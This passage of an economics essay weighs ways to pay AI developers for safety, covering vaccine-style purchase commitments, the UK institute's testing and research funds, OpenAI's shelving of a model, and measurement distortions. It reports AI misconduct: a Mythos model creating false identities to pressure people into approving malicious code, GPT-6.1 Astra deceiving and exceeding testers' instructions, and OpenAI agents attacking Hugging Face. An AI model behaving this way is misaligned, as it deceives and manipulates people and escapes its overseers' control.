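It is much harder to say how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. GSK and Pfizer supplied the first two vaccines, both of which were in late development when the donors made their pledge, so the money probably did more to expand production than to spur invention. A rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, spread more slowly in the same countries, but it differed in other ways too. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the 2020 paper, suggests further robustness checks on the paper's estimates. The medical charity Médecins Sans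 Frontières argued that the companies charged too much. It wanted the three doses a child needs to cost $5, while their base price could reach $10.50.

Donors don't know a company's costs, so they can easily set the price too high or too low. One reason to err on the generous side is that an excessive price wastes some money, while a price that is slightly too low may result in no product.

The same approach could pay for care with applicants' records. Suppose this care costs a developer $12 million. Donors could offer $1 for each of the first 20 million loan files that banks process with a model that passes an independent test. The developer would earn money only if banks used the model, which is an advantage over a prize for passing the test. But developers replace their models every few months, so someone would have to repeat the test each time, whereas a vaccine's composition stays the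 same after approval. There is also no test of care yet that has the authority of the World Health Organization's approval of vaccines.

### Public testing and research funds

Governments also pay for information about models. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and tests models from the leading developers. According to a news report posted by US Rep. Lieu's office, the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model created false online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. Publishing such a result hurts the developer if customers or regulators react to it. A finding about behavior that affects only outsiders puts less pressure on the developer, because customers may ignore it.

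The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on making AI systems behave as intended. It began with £15 million in July 2025 and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. The £27 million is about 1% of ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue as of December 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. This funding makes safer methods cheaper to develop, but no developer earns more by using them in a product.

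### The developer as its own payer

A developer can set its own standard for releasing a model and bear the cost when a model fails to meet it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what testers asked it to do without checking back for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up a model that many customers would have paid for.

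This is only partly a case of rewarding a neglected attribute. Customers also suffer when a model deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could have lost business by releasing the model. The delay was also short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company was under outside pressure as well. Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in the year, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI announced a slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down.

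Competition makes such restraint harder to keep up. Suppose a developer values avoiding a flawed release at 12. If its rivals are far behind, it loses 5 by delaying a month, so it waits. If a rival has just caught up, it loses 20 by the same delay, so it releases the model. Some burdens of caution also recur. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a less careful rival would avoid.

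OpenAI's safety framework has allowed for this problem. Under a clause quoted by Fortune (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly, but the clause still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive.

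OpenAI now argues for rules that would also bind its rivals. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for mandatory safety documentation before a developer continues a major training run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later post in which the company says that a developer that shows restraint alone can fall behind. The post proposes limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work, but it does not settle where the first limit should be or how developers would pass it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks for government measures that "shift incentives".

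These requests fit the theory that regulation makes promises believable, but a leading company might also want rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. We can't tell from the requests alone which motive matters more. Competing companies may also need a government to impose the rules, because competition law restricts agreements between them to delay their products.

### Whether a new measure creates new gaps

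Every payer must base payment on something it can measure, and the agent may then shift effort away from whatever the measure omits. A payer acting on behalf of outsiders could therefore end up harming them.

Suppose care has two parts, keeping applicants' records accurate and explaining refusals clearly, and a public agency can measure only the records. Customers pay a bonus of 1/2 each for accuracy and speed, and effort on any of the four attributes raises the marginal cost of the others by 0.5, as before. Without the agency, the developer reduces both parts of care by 0.40. If the agency adds a bonus of 1/4 for records, record-keeping returns to its original level, while explanations fall by 0.50 instead of 0.40. The agency's bonus makes applicants worse off only if explanations matter to them more than four times as much as records.

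The objection is therefore correct that a new measure creates a new distortion, but that distortion does not necessarily cancel the benefit. The distortion is most serious when the unmeasured part matters far more than the measured part, or when the two compete strongly for the same effort. An agency can limit the damage by adding a second measure, as China did with its limit on needless refusals, or by changing its tests without notice so that developers cannot prepare for particular questions.

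Liability is less exposed to this problem because it can apply to harms that nobody thought to test for. It works best when victims can see a harm and trace its source, so tests are better suited to harms that only an expert can find. Applicants could supply some of the missing information if lenders had to tell them when they used a model to assess an application, give reasons for a refusal and let them challenge it. Each successful challenge would cost the lender money, giving it a reason to ask the developer for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.
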